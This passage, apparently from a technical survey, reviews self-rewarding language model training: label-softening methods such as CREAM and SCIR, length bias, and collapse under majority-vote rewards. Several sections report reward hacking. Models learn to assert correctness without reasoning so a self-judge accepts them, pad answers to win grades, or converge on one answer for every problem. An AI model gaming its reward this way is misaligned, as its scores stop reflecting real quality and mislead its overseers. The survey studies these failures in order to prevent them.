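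The version without a future model allows a more even comparison. After two rounds it had also written about 140,000 answers, and its raw win rate was 19.69%, the same as the baseline's after four. Its length-controlled win rate was about a point higher, and it had used half as many DPO runs and prompts. Using old answers still looks more efficient, but some of the full method's 10-point lead may come from sampling more answers.

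### Other ways to keep the signal

SPIN, which trains a model to prefer human answers to its own, has the same problem once the two become similar. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) adds a second comparison, between the model's recent answers and those of the initial model. The initial answers never change, so this comparison remains useful after the first one weakens. *SPACE* (2025) changes the loss function and reports stable gains over iterations. Both methods still need human answers, which self-rewarding was meant to avoid.

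*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) addresses the loss of variety by changing how researchers choose pairs. The chosen answer is the most unusual one above a reward threshold, and the rejected answer is the least unusual one below a threshold. In the tomato example, answers A, B and D all averaged at least 4. If the threshold were 4 and B's bare list were the least like the others, B would be the chosen answer even though A scored higher. This keeps the model's answers varied but narrows the quality gap within each pair, so it works only if the judge can reliably tell which answers clear the threshold.

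Developers can also change the prompts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends discarding any group of answers that all receive the same reward, since it produces no gradient, and sampling another prompt instead. This keeps training batches full but requires generating more answers. The guide also recommends giving partial credit, so that two imperfect answers can receive different rewards.

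J-Zero's challenger keeps writing tasks that are hard for the solver, but the version with a frozen judge still levelled off after about three rounds. The later gains therefore depended on updating the judge as well as on harder tasks.

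## How can unreliable self-assigned preferences be filtered or softened?

When two answers are about equally good, a self-rewarding model still labels one chosen and the other rejected, unless their scores tie exactly. DPO then treats the label as certain. Its loss keeps falling as the margin between the two answers grows, so training pushes the model towards complete confidence in a choice that may depend on one inaccurate score. Two methods, CREAM and Self-Consistent Internal Rewards, estimate which labels are doubtful and reduce their effect on training.

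### How a wrong label reaches the next round

Suppose answers X and Y to the tomato question are equally good, but a grading error makes X the winner. If training changes their probabilities as much as in the earlier DPO example, the rewards implied by DPO's formula now give X a 62% chance of being the better answer. If the model uses these rewards to label the next round, it picks X again. A second update of the same size raises that chance to 73% without any new evidence about either answer.

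Written grades carry the error forward less directly, through the weights that the judge and actor share. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the harm this does in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety questions for three rounds, with the model judging its own answers and GPT-5 providing reference verdicts. In some runs, they flipped a share of the labels that the model had got right.

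| Correct labels flipped | Labels matching GPT-5 at the start | Change in answer quality after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | +2.3 points |
| 5% | 80.6% | +0.3 points |
| 10% | About 76% | −6.1 points |
| 15% | 72.1% | −13.3 points |

Repeat runs kept the judge frozen at its starting point. The first update was the same with either judge, and with 15% of correct labels flipped it lowered answer quality by only about half a point. After that, quality fell by another 12.8 points with the changing judge and by 0.1 with the frozen one. Most of the decline therefore came from the wrong labels' effect on the judge.

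This is the frozen-judge control that the original and meta-rewarding experiments lacked, though on a much narrower task. With no labels flipped, freezing the judge lowered performance by only 0.7 points, so updating it brought little benefit even when training went well.

### CREAM: agreement between successive models

*CREAM* (Wang, He et al., 2024; ICLR 2025) proposed softening labels according to how well the current model's rankings agree with the previous model's. The reasoning is that when two answers are about equally good, a small change in the model can easily reverse their order.

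For each prompt, the model writes five answers. It ranks them by the rewards implied by DPO, which are the changes in their log-probabilities since the initial model. The researchers chose this over written grades because models with about 7 billion parameters graded poorly. The previous model then ranks the same answers, and Kendall's tau measures the agreement between the two rankings. The consistency rate $C$ puts tau on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages it over all $N$ prompts:

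$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\tau_j + 1}{2}$$

The loss combines the original label with its reverse:

$$\mathcal{L} = -C \log \sigma(m) - (1-C)\log\sigma(-m)$$

Suppose the current model ranks five answers in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the previous model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The models disagree on two of the ten pairs of answers. Tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6, so this prompt contributes 0.8 to the average. Without ties, the contribution is the share of pairs that both models put in the same order.

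If $C$ were 0.8 overall, the loss would be lowest at a margin of about 1.39 and would rise with further confidence. A judge with 80% accuracy can support the same margin. CREAM in effect uses agreement between the two models to estimate how often the labels are right.

### Did CREAM's gains last?

Wang and colleagues compared CREAM with plain self-rewarding, using DPO's implied rewards in both. The table shows average accuracy for Llama 3 on five tests of science, social reasoning and mathematics, over five rounds that the paper labels M2 to M6:

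| Stage | Plain self-rewarding | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| After seed training | 80.24% | 80.24% |
| After round 1 | 80.99% | 81.72% |
| After round 2 | 80.71% | 83.37% |
| After round 3 | 79.32% | 83.65% |
| After round 4 | 75.55% | 83.08% |
| After round 5 | 68.59% | 82.73% |

Plain self-rewarding peaked after one round and then lost more than 12 points, while CREAM peaked after three and lost less than one point. CREAM also did slightly better after two rounds than a run in which an external reward model, helped by known answers, chose the pairs (82.12%). Because the prompts included training questions from the same five tests, these results don't show whether the gains would extend to other tasks.

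With Llama 2, CREAM mainly prevented a decline in performance. Over two rounds, plain self-rewarding lowered the average from 49.35% to 40.08%, while CREAM raised it to 50.51%. Training with the external labels raised it to 59.35%, so the model could improve much more than it did with its own labels.

Simpler ways of restraining the training also helped. On Llama 3, giving the DPO loss a quarter of its usual weight produced 81.32% after two rounds, and a hand-picked constant $C$ produced 81.29%. Both beat plain self-rewarding but scored about two points below CREAM. On Llama 2, the constant reached 49.95%, close to CREAM's result, so most of the benefit there didn't depend on measuring agreement.

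CREAM also softens every label in a round by the same amount, so it reduces confidence generally rather than singling out doubtful pairs. When Wang and colleagues used each prompt's own consistency rate instead, Llama 3's average after two rounds was 82.24%, compared with 83.37% for the standard method, which averages the rate across prompts. They argue that averaging gives a less noisy estimate, which is plausible with only five answers per prompt.

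The first-round gain is harder to explain. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points, even though the reported initial average $C$ was 0.39, which gives the reversed labels more weight than the original ones. With that weighting, the loss is lowest when the model slightly prefers the answer it had ranked last. Agreement may have been low partly because the two models used different methods to rank the answers. The initial model had no earlier round to draw on, so it ranked them by their plain log-probabilities, not by changes in log-probability. CREAM probably didn't produce the first-round gain by identifying the reliable labels.

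Zhu and colleagues later tested CREAM. On safety questions, Llama-3.2-3B started with an answer quality of 88.6%, but its labels matched GPT-5's only 71.8% of the time. After three rounds, its answer quality had fallen to 45.4% with plain self-rewarding and 56.4% with CREAM. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Qwen3-4B rose from 62.4% to 69.6% with plain self-rewarding and to 69.8% with CREAM. CREAM slowed the smaller model's decline but did not stop it, and it made almost no difference where plain self-rewarding already worked.

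### Self-Consistent Internal Rewards: two signals in one model

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (February 2025) compares two reward signals within the same model. One is the model's judgment when it is prompted to grade or compare answers, and the other is the reward implied by DPO.

In a plain self-rewarding run on Mistral 7B, the two signals disagreed on the winner in 49.5%, 50.3% and 52.5% of new pairs over the three rounds, about as often as two coin flips would. If the signals' errors are independent, a disagreement rate of exactly 50% means that at least one signal is no better than chance. That signal is more likely to be the judge, since its accuracy on RewardBench was only about 50%.

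Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR) trains the two signals to agree and uses DPO only on pairs where they do. In each round, the model writes four answers to each of 4,000 prompts, and the researchers pick two of the four at random to form an unlabelled pair. At every training step, the model computes two probabilities that the first answer is better:

- $P$ comes from the reward implied by DPO.
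- $Q$ is the probability that the judge names the first answer, averaged over two judging prompts with the answers in both orders.

If both signals favor the same answer, the model trains on the pair with DPO. A separate consistency loss applies when either signal is more than 70% confident, and trains the other signal towards it. Suppose $P$ is 0.8 and $Q$ is 0.4. The signals disagree, so DPO skips the pair. $P$ passes the 70% threshold, so the consistency loss trains the judge to favor the first answer. The judge is only 60% confident in the second answer, so the loss doesn't train $P$ towards $Q$.

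The part of the loss that trains the judge has two terms. The first measures how far $Q$ is from $P$, and the second, $H(Q)$, measures the judge's uncertainty. Together they simplify to

$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) + H(Q) = -\big[Q \log P + (1-Q)\log(1-P)\big]$$

$P$ stays fixed during this step. If $P$ is 0.8, the loss is lowest when $Q$ is 1, so a signal that is 80% confident trains the other towards certainty. SCIR includes the uncertainty term to prevent both signals from settling at 50%. It therefore makes the model more confident about its preferences, whereas CREAM limits that confidence.

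The paper reports length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for SCIR and three other sources of labels, all starting from Mistral 7B:

| Stage | Written grades | Implied rewards | External reward model | SCIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | 10.65% | 10.66% | 10.18% | 10.81% |
| After round 1 | 12.58% | 10.43% | 12.09% | 14.51% |
| After round 2 | 11.37% | 12.52% | 14.09% | 18.49% |
| After round 3 | 10.74% | 14.15% | 15.91% | 24.92% |

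With written grades, the win rate peaked after the first round and then fell back to its starting level. SCIR's gains grew in every round, although some of its final lead may come from longer answers, despite the correction for length. Its answers went from an average of 953 characters to 1,941, while the other models' final averages stayed below 1,400.

The gains ended sooner on Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned. SCIR raised its win rate from 22.06% to 28.81% in the first round and 34.83% in the second, but only to 35.02% in the third. With written grades, the same model's win rate rose from 23.52% to a peak of 26.74%, then fell to 24.01%.

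Neither half of the method alone accounts for all of the gains. When the researchers repeated Mistral 7B's third round, the win rate reached 22.69% without the consistency loss and 22.43% without DPO on the agreed pairs. Both versions kept well over half of the round's 6.4-point gain.

### Can the signals agree and still be wrong?

Agreement between two signals is useful only if it correlates with accuracy, and signals from the same model can share a mistake. Majority voting over final answers also has this weakness.

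In CREAM's experiments, agreement between successive models rose to 0.92, but the model ranked no more than 70% of test pairs correctly. A consistency rate of 0.92 allows a margin of about 2.44, while an accuracy of 70% supports only 0.85. The training pairs are probably easier than the test pairs, because they consist of the best- and worst-ranked of five answers, so these figures may exaggerate the problem. But successive models are likely to agree even on mistakes, since the current model learned from its predecessor's labels.

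A check from outside the model might catch some of those mistakes. Wang and colleagues tried this by replacing the previous model's ranking with one from the external reward model. With this change, Llama 2 averaged 50.2% after one round, compared with 48.8% for standard CREAM. Llama 3's averages were almost equal for the two versions, at 81.6% and 81.7%. The outside check helped the weaker model, whose own rankings were presumably less reliable.

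The evidence for SCIR is more favorable. On RewardBench, its two signals were more accurate on pairs where they agreed than either was alone. This is what one would expect if their errors were at least partly independent. If two independent signals are each right with probability $p$, the probability that they are right when they agree is

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

With $p = 0.6$, this is about 69%. With $p = 0.5$, it is still 50%, so agreement doesn't help when the signals carry no information.

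Training the signals to agree also makes them less independent. As agreement rises, the filter removes fewer pairs, and a confident mistake by one signal can become a mistake by both. This didn't visibly harm SCIR in three rounds. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, accuracy on agreed pairs rose from round to round, while it gradually fell in the plain self-rewarding run. Three rounds may be too few for shared errors to build up.

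A judge's confidence in a single verdict can also help identify doubtful labels. *CAMEL* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-14B judged pairs from a public preference dataset, its high-confidence verdicts were much more likely to be correct. *CAMEL* didn't test this on answers the judge wrote itself, where the causes of a mistaken verdict may also make the judge confident in it. *GRAM-R$^2$* (2025) filters the data used to train a judge. The judge labels new pairs, and the researchers discard unreliable labels and poor explanations so that errors don't spread through later rounds.

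### Protecting the judge from bad labels

Zhu and colleagues took a different approach, which leaves the labels alone and limits how much training on them can change the judge. Before the first round, they choose 16 pairs of questions and answers. At the start of each round, they compute the gradient of the judge's verdict on each one, which gives the directions in which a change to the model's parameters would most affect its judging. During training, they halve the part of each update $\Delta$ that lies along those directions:

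$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = \Delta - 0.5\,\Pi\Delta$$

Here $\Pi\Delta$ is, to a first approximation, the part of the update that would affect the verdicts. The method needs no outside labels and added about 2.4% to the time per round.

On Llama-3.2-3B, the method kept answer quality at 84.4% after three rounds, compared with 56.4% for CREAM and 88.6% initially. On three stronger models that improved without protection, it lowered answer quality by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

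The method restricts good changes to the judge as well as bad ones. In a normal run on Llama-3.1-8B, Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5's labels to classify the changes the method had removed. Measured by squared size, about 45% would have made the judge more accurate and 40% less accurate, with the rest unclear. Freezing the judge worked almost as well for this model, with a final answer quality of 91.5% compared with 91.9% for the method.

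## When does a rising self-reward stop meaning better answers?

A self-reward is useful only while better answers get higher rewards. Reward drift is a growing gap between the reward a model gives itself and the quality of its answers by an outside measure. It can develop because the model and its evaluators both favor long or polished answers, because the model learns to write wrong answers that persuade the judge, or because a model rewarded for agreement among its own answers converges on a wrong one.

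### Longer answers, higher grades

In the original loop, answers became much longer as the win rate rose:

| Stage | Average answer length | AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| After seed training | 1,092 | 9.94% |
| After round 1 | 1,552 | 15.38% |
| After round 2 | 2,552 | 20.44% |

Yuan and colleagues don't name the unit, but it is probably characters, which AlpacaEval normally uses.

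If the model and GPT-4 both overrate long answers, the self-reward and the win rate can rise together without the answers getting better. When two answers are equally good, the model tends to choose the longer one, so DPO trains it to write longer answers, which GPT-4 then scores higher for their length.

Longer answers could in principle explain a gain this large. In tests by Dubois and colleagues, asking one model for detailed instead of concise answers multiplied its odds of winning by about six, compared with the 2.3-fold rise in the original loop. But the win rate did not rise in proportion to length, since the second round lengthened answers by more than twice as much as the first and raised the win rate by slightly less.

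### Choosing shorter answers on purpose

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that answers keep getting longer if the highest-graded answer is always the chosen one and the lowest-graded is always the rejected one. It therefore uses a rule with one setting, $\rho$, between 0 and 1. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest grades for a prompt. Answers count as similarly good if their grade is at least

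$$S_{\max} - \rho\,(S_{\max} - S_{\min})$$

and the shortest of these becomes the chosen answer. Answers count as similarly bad if their grade is at most

$$S_{\min} + \rho\,(S_{\max} - S_{\min})$$

and the longest of these becomes the rejected answer.

If the grades run from 3 to 5 and $\rho$ is 0.4, the cut-offs are 4.2 and 3.8. Here are seven invented answers to one prompt:

| Answer | Average grade | Characters |
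|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 2,600 |
| B | 4.64 | 2,100 |
| C | 4.27 | 1,500 |
| D | 4.00 | 1,900 |
| E | 3.73 | 2,400 |
| F | 3.36 | 1,700 |
| G | 3.00 | 1,200 |

Without the rule, the model would learn to prefer A to G, and the chosen answer would be more than twice as long as the rejected one. With the rule, it learns to prefer C to E, and the chosen answer is 900 characters shorter.

The rule also reduces the difference in quality between the two answers. A and G are two points apart, but C and E differ by only 0.54. The rule guarantees a gap of only $1 - 2\rho$ times the range of grades, or 0.4 points in this example. Judges are less reliable when answers are close in quality, so a strong setting reduces the bias towards length but makes the labels noisier.

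Wu and colleagues tested several settings in the fourth round of their self-rewarding baseline:

| Self-rewarding baseline | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 3 | 34.87% | 34.59% | 1,967 |
| After round 4, $\rho = 0$ | 34.68% | 36.11% | 2,063 |
| After round 4, $\rho = 0.1$ | 35.49% | 35.37% | 2,005 |
| After round 4, $\rho = 0.3$ | 35.83% | 31.95% | 1,806 |
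| After round 4, filtering at 2,500 characters | 32.90% | 33.33% | 1,982 |

Raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.3 made answers 12% shorter and lowered the raw win rate from 36.11% to 31.95%. The length-controlled win rate rose by about a point, which could be noise. The safest reading is that the answers were about as good as before, even though the raw win rate fell.

In the run with $\rho = 0$, a developer watching only the raw win rate would have made the opposite error and counted round 4 as a success. The raw win rate rose by 1.5 points in that round, but the length-controlled win rate fell by 0.2.

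The meta-rewarding model needed a stronger setting. With $\rho = 0.3$, its answers still grew from 2,064 to 2,127 characters in round 4, while with $\rho = 0.4$ they fell to 2,003. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* doesn't explain the difference, but this model's judge may have had a stronger preference for long answers.

Developers can also reward brevity directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, rewarding it based on how it answered two questions about its own solutions: whether the final answer was correct, and whether the solution was between 200 and 500 characters long. They gave the model the measured length so that it didn't have to estimate. By the end of training, solutions were nearly half as long as with the correctness question alone, with no significant loss of accuracy.

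Length is the easiest of these preferences to control because a program can count characters. There is no equally simple way to measure needless lists, a confident tone or a redundant closing summary.

### A judge that can be persuaded

The correctness question worked very well at first. Rentschler and Roberts started with Qwen3-4B-Base and trained it on GSM8K. The model wrote six solutions to each problem. The same model, with its current weights, then read each solution and estimated the probability that "Yes" was the right reply to the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of that probability:

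$$r = \log p(\text{Yes})$$

Training used a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by its standard deviation.

Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, and across six trials it stayed close to that of otherwise identical runs rewarded using the answer key. Some of the gain probably came from better formatting, since a solution counted as correct only if its final answer was in the required box. But the runs with the answer key had the same advantage, so the comparison between the two rewards is still informative.

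The researchers then continued training long after accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy eventually dropped sharply, while the reward kept climbing. The solutions had become formulaic, and the model asserted that its answer was correct instead of giving the reasoning to show it. Rentschler and Roberts link this to acquiescence bias, a tendency to answer yes.

The collapse came so late that a shorter experiment would have shown only the success. The 100-step runs with a calibrated judge described earlier may also have been too short to reveal a collapse.

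A panel of judges did not prevent the collapse either. The researchers averaged the rewards from Qwen and three frozen models: Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo-Base. The reward curve was smoother, but accuracy still fell late in training because the model learned to write wrong solutions in a style that most of the judges accepted.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Majority voting rewards answers that match the model's most common one, so it doesn't rely on a judge that could be misled. Prasad and colleagues used it for two rounds of training on preference pairs. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used it as the reward for reinforcement learning and trained for much longer.

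At each training step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. A solution earned 1 if its final answer matched the majority answer and 0 otherwise. The training method, RLOO, compares each solution's reward with the average of the other 31.

In the shirt problem, the right answer is $50. If 19 of the 32 solutions give $48 and the other 13 give $50, each $48 solution has an advantage of 1 − 18/31, or about 0.42, while each $50 solution has an advantage of 0 − 19/31, or about −0.61. The update makes the wrong answer more common, so it is more likely to win the next vote as well.

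*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proposition that, under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer to a prompt converges to 1 during training, whether or not that answer is right. The reward therefore helps only where the most likely answer is already correct, as it is on many problems.

Training with majority voting produced large gains at first. The researchers trained separate copies of the model on three sets of problems and tested them on the held-out AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. At its peak, each run roughly doubled the starting model's average accuracy. On MATH and on AIME problems from earlier years, the peak matched training with known answers.

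On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The peak was around 75% of the final accuracy that training with known answers reached. Each step used 16 problems, so the decline began after about 6,400 to 9,600 problems, before the model had trained on the whole set once.

After 1,200 steps, the model gave the same final answer to every problem, surrounded by incoherent text. Giving one answer to everything earns the maximum reward because the solutions always agree, and it can be easier to learn than solving hard problems.

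The self-reward and the model's divergence from its starting point both jumped at about the time accuracy began to fall. The divergence measured how differently the trained model and the starting model chose their words.

The difficulty of the problems seems to affect when the collapse happens. On MATH, which is easier, a similar collapse appeared only after more than two passes through the 12,000 problems, or about 1,500 steps. When the researchers trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, accuracy held up through three passes, or nearly 1,100 steps, and came close to the accuracy reached by training on the full set with known answers. They could find the easy problems without an answer key by choosing those on which the model's answers already agreed with one another.

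But training on easy problems may only have postponed the collapse. The self-reward quickly approached its maximum, which left the model little to learn from, and Shafayat and colleagues say that longer training could still cause one. Very small training sets seem to avoid collapse for a similar reason. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon gave almost the same answer each time it attempted a problem. Once all 32 solutions agree, every advantage is zero and training on that problem stops.

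Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO, but it remained stable on MATH and had mixed results on the older AIME problems. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority voting. The model improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output.

The same paper also tested self-certainty, a reward for being confident about each next word, and performance collapsed in every setting. Confidence is even easier to raise than agreement, since the model doesn't have to reach the same final answer twice.

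*M-GRPO* (2025) reports that sampling more answers per prompt for the vote raised the best performance and slowed the collapse, but did not prevent it. A larger sample gives a better estimate of the model's most common answer, which doesn't help if that answer is wrong.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared a range of rewards based on a model's confidence or self-agreement and found that performance rose and then fell with all of them. They argue that these rewards sharpen the model's initial preferences, so they succeed only where its confidence matches correctness. Their study excludes loops like the one Yuan and colleagues used, in which the model writes out a grade, so the pattern may not apply there.

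They also report preliminary evidence that rewards based on checking answers can keep improving a model without this collapse. The idea is reasonable because checking is often easier than solving. But the model that Rentschler and Roberts trained also checked answers, and its reward failed once the model learned to write solutions that passed the check.

### Stopping early

Early stopping keeps the best version of the model and discards later ones. On DAPO, Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the problems, about 174, and used their known answers to decide when to stop. Accuracy on all the test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so this small sample was enough to keep most of the gain.

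Early stopping doesn't fix the reward, though. Training with known answers on DAPO kept improving the model after majority voting had peaked, and early stopping misses those gains.

Detecting when a rising self-reward stops meaning better answers also requires a measure that doesn't share the judge's biases. Claude 2, which helped decide when to stop training in the original loop, may not have met this requirement. If it shared the earlier Claude model's bias toward padded answers, its comparisons would have encouraged longer answers instead of revealing the problem.

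Developers who have no known answers to check against could watch for a sudden jump in the self-reward, which accompanied the collapse on DAPO. This signal is less promising when the judge can be persuaded, because the reward may just keep rising as it did while the answers were really improving.

### Freezing the judge or the labels

Shafayat and colleagues took the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer to each problem before training and used these answers as the answer key throughout. Training was much more stable than when the majority answers were updated during training, and performance was comparable. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports less collapse when the reward does not come directly from the current model.

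Fixed votes cannot drift towards the same answer for every problem, because the model's later outputs can't change them. Any mistakes in the votes are permanent, but they don't multiply.

A frozen judge gives weaker protection because it still has to read new solutions, and the model can learn to write text that the judge misreads in the same way every time. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiments, a frozen Qwen judge did about as well as one that changed during training. But with frozen SmolLM3 or Gemma 3 judges, accuracy peaked and then declined.

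Freezing the judge helps most when the judge is getting worse. In Zhu and colleagues' safety experiments, where wrong labels damaged the judge, freezing it prevented nearly all of the decline. Freezing does not correct a bias the judge had from the start, such as AutoJ-13B's apparent preference for longer answers.

### Staying close to the starting model

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model being trained and the starting model, which measures how far apart their probabilities are. Shafayat and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 on DAPO, but the penalty was too small to prevent the collapse.

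Suppose the answer that the model finally gave to everything had a starting probability of one in a million. Always giving that answer would incur a penalty of

$$0.001 \times \ln(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 0.014$$

for the change in the answer alone. The incoherent text around it would add more, but the reward for perfect agreement is 1.

A coefficient of 0.1 would raise the penalty to about 1.4, more than the model could gain from agreement. But it would also penalize useful changes a hundred times as heavily, because the penalty depends on how far the model has moved, not on whether its answers have improved. He et al. found that the timing of collapse depended more on the model's initial preferences than on engineering choices, so tuning this coefficient may help only a little.

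DPO has the same kind of limit, set by $\beta$, but in repeated rounds the reference is usually the model from the previous round, so small changes can add up from round to round. A bias toward longer answers can build up this way without any sudden change.

### A few known answers

A small number of outside labels did more to prevent the collapse in the GSM8K experiment than the panel of judges did. Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer in the judge's prompt for some problems. Accuracy stayed stable during extended training when the judge had answers for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it had them for 1%.

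They suggest that these examples anchor the judge's idea of correctness. The logarithm in the reward probably helps too, because it makes a confident "no" very costly. Suppose an honest solution gets a "Yes" probability of 0.8, while a persuasive wrong one gets 0.99 when the judge can't see the correct answer and 0.0001 when it can. The persuasive solution then gains about 0.21 on each ordinary problem and loses about 9.0 on each problem with a known answer:

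| Problems with known answers | Average advantage of the persuasive wrong solution |
|---|---|
| None | +0.21 |
| 1% | +0.12 |
| 10% | −0.71 |

In this example, 10% is more than enough to make persuasion a losing strategy, and 1% removes nearly half of its advantage. If the reward were the probability itself, the persuasive solution would still score about 0.09 higher with 10%.

These results come from a single model on problems with one short correct answer. An open-ended request has no single correct answer to put in the judge's prompt, so a developer would need human ratings or other outside evidence. Nobody has shown that 1% of those would be enough.

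Training with known answers also doesn't stop a self-reward from favoring one quality at the expense of another. Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base on questions from eight reading-comprehension datasets, using the answer key alone or together with the model's own judgment of whether the passage supported each answer. The combined reward led to higher accuracy than the answer key alone on a separate test where passages contradict common knowledge (70.4% versus 61.8%). But it lowered average accuracy on the eight datasets from 62.1% to 57.0%. About two-thirds of that fall came from DROP, where many answers require arithmetic and accuracy dropped from 50.7% to 24.2%. The model may have judged calculated answers to be unsupported because they don't appear in the passage.

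## How much depends on the starting model and seed data?

The first round can only use the judgment the model already has from pretraining, instruction training and seed data. When Yuan and colleagues left out the seed gradings, the loop produced about 90% fewer training pairs. In a later comparison of five starting models, self-rewarding more than doubled the win rates of four but hardly changed the smallest model's.

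### Leaving out the seed gradings

Yuan and colleagues repeated their two rounds without the 1,630 evaluation examples, starting from the SFT baseline.

The baseline could grade answers, but not reliably. It didn't always give a score in the required format, and when it did, the scores typically converged on 4. That meant many ties, which yield no pairs. Both runs began with the same number of prompts, so the yields are directly comparable:

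| | With seed gradings | Without seed gradings |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in round 1 | 3,964 | 541 |
| Pairs in round 2 | 6,942 | 429 |
| Share of prompts giving a pair, round 1 | about 79% | about 11% |
| Share of prompts giving a pair, round 2 | about 46% | about 3% |

Even with these few pairs, the model improved on the SFT baseline after the first round and improved further after the second. But it stayed far behind the model trained on seed gradings, and the gap grew in the second round.

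This could be because the run had fewer pairs, less accurate labels, or both. Under the formula given earlier, the best margin is about 0.62 at the baseline's judging accuracy of 65.1%, and 1.31 at the 78.7% reached after training on the gradings. Training on only 541 of the better-labelled pairs would have shown how much the number of pairs mattered, but Yuan and colleagues don't report such a run.

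The SFT baseline wrote the seed gradings, and human rankings were used only to choose among them, so the gradings probably taught the model little about quality that it couldn't already express. They may mainly have made it grade in the right format, use more of the scale and agree with people more consistently.

A model with extensive instruction training may need such examples less, as the 0.4-point gain in judging accuracy on Llama-3-8B-Instruct suggested.

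### The wording of the rubric

The grading rubric mattered even more than the examples. The SFT baseline's judging accuracy was 65.1% with the additive rubric but only 26.6% with the multiple-choice one. The share of instructions for which it ranked all the answers in the same order as humans fell from 10.1% to 1.1%.

Both rubrics use a five-point scale and cover similar qualities, but the multiple-choice one describes five kinds of answer, and the model must pick the description that fits. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model struggled to break this choice into separate questions about quality.

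The descriptions also mix quality with style. Under the multiple-choice rubric, a complete and helpful answer gets a 3 if it reads like a blog post, and an answer that draws on personal experience can get a 1. People wrote the answers in this test, so some good ones may have lost points for sounding human. That would help explain why the scores tended to go against the human rankings, but Yuan and colleagues didn't check this. The additive rubric also favors answers that sound like an AI assistant's, but only for its last two points.

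*Self-Rewarding Language Models* didn't train a model with the weaker rubric. If the rubric's labels had been right only 26.6% of the time on the model's own answers, DPO's loss would have been lowest when the better answer's implicit reward was about 1.01 below the worse answer's, so training would have taught the model to prefer the worse answers.

### Five starting models

In their work on Temporal Self-Rewarding, Wang and colleagues also ran the plain self-rewarding loop on five models. Each trained on the same seed data, made up of 5,000 instruction examples and 1,871 evaluation examples, and then went through four rounds. Each cell shows the score after seed training and after the fourth round:

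| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.86% → 3.42% | 2.99% → 3.37% | 1.2% → 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.96% → 19.69% | 8.73% → 19.92% | 6.3% → 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.80% → 32.91% | 19.96% → 35.57% | 13.0% → 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.70% → 18.14% | 11.45% → 21.53% | 12.7% → 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.45% → 27.58% | 12.72% → 25.48% | 6.3% → 12.8% |

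The 3B model's raw win rate rose by about half a point, which is four or five of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and could easily be noise. It peaked at 3.85% after the first of four rounds.

The larger models are harder to rank because their gains are similar after correcting for length, even though the models differ up to tenfold in size. On the length-controlled measure, the odds of winning rose 2.1-fold for Qwen2.5 7B, 2.2-fold for Llama 70B, 2.3-fold for Mistral 7B and 2.6-fold for Llama 8B, but only 1.1-fold for the 3B model. The gap between Mistral and Qwen, which are about the same size, is larger on the raw win rate, where Mistral gained 19 points and Qwen gained 10.

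On Arena-Hard, by contrast, Llama 70B's score tripled, while the 8B model's rose by only 2.5 points. A larger starting model may therefore matter more for difficult requests than for the simpler ones in AlpacaEval, but a single run at each size isn't enough to establish this.

These results also understate what each model could learn from its own judgments. With the fix described earlier, which uses older answers as the rejected ones, Qwen2.5 7B reached a raw win rate of 35.90%, about twice its result with the plain loop.

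The seed gradings in these runs relied on more outside help than those in the original. GPT-4o graded answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and the researchers kept the examples where its ranking matched the dataset's ratings. Wang and colleagues describe those ratings as human, although the UltraFeedback paper's title refers to "Scaled AI Feedback".

GPT-4o also judged all three benchmarks, so the models may have learned some of the benchmark judge's preferences before the first round. All five models had the same seed data, which makes the comparison fairer, but a larger model might have learned more of GPT-4o's way of grading. Wang and colleagues don't report how accurately each model judged. The 3B model could have failed because it graded badly, because its answers were too uniformly poor, or both.

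### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's judgment could improve its answers before any training takes place. Their method is to sample many answers, have the same model check each one, and compare the quality of the answers that pass with the quality of all of them. They call the difference the generation-verification gap:

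$$\text{gap} = J(\pi_w) - J(\pi)$$

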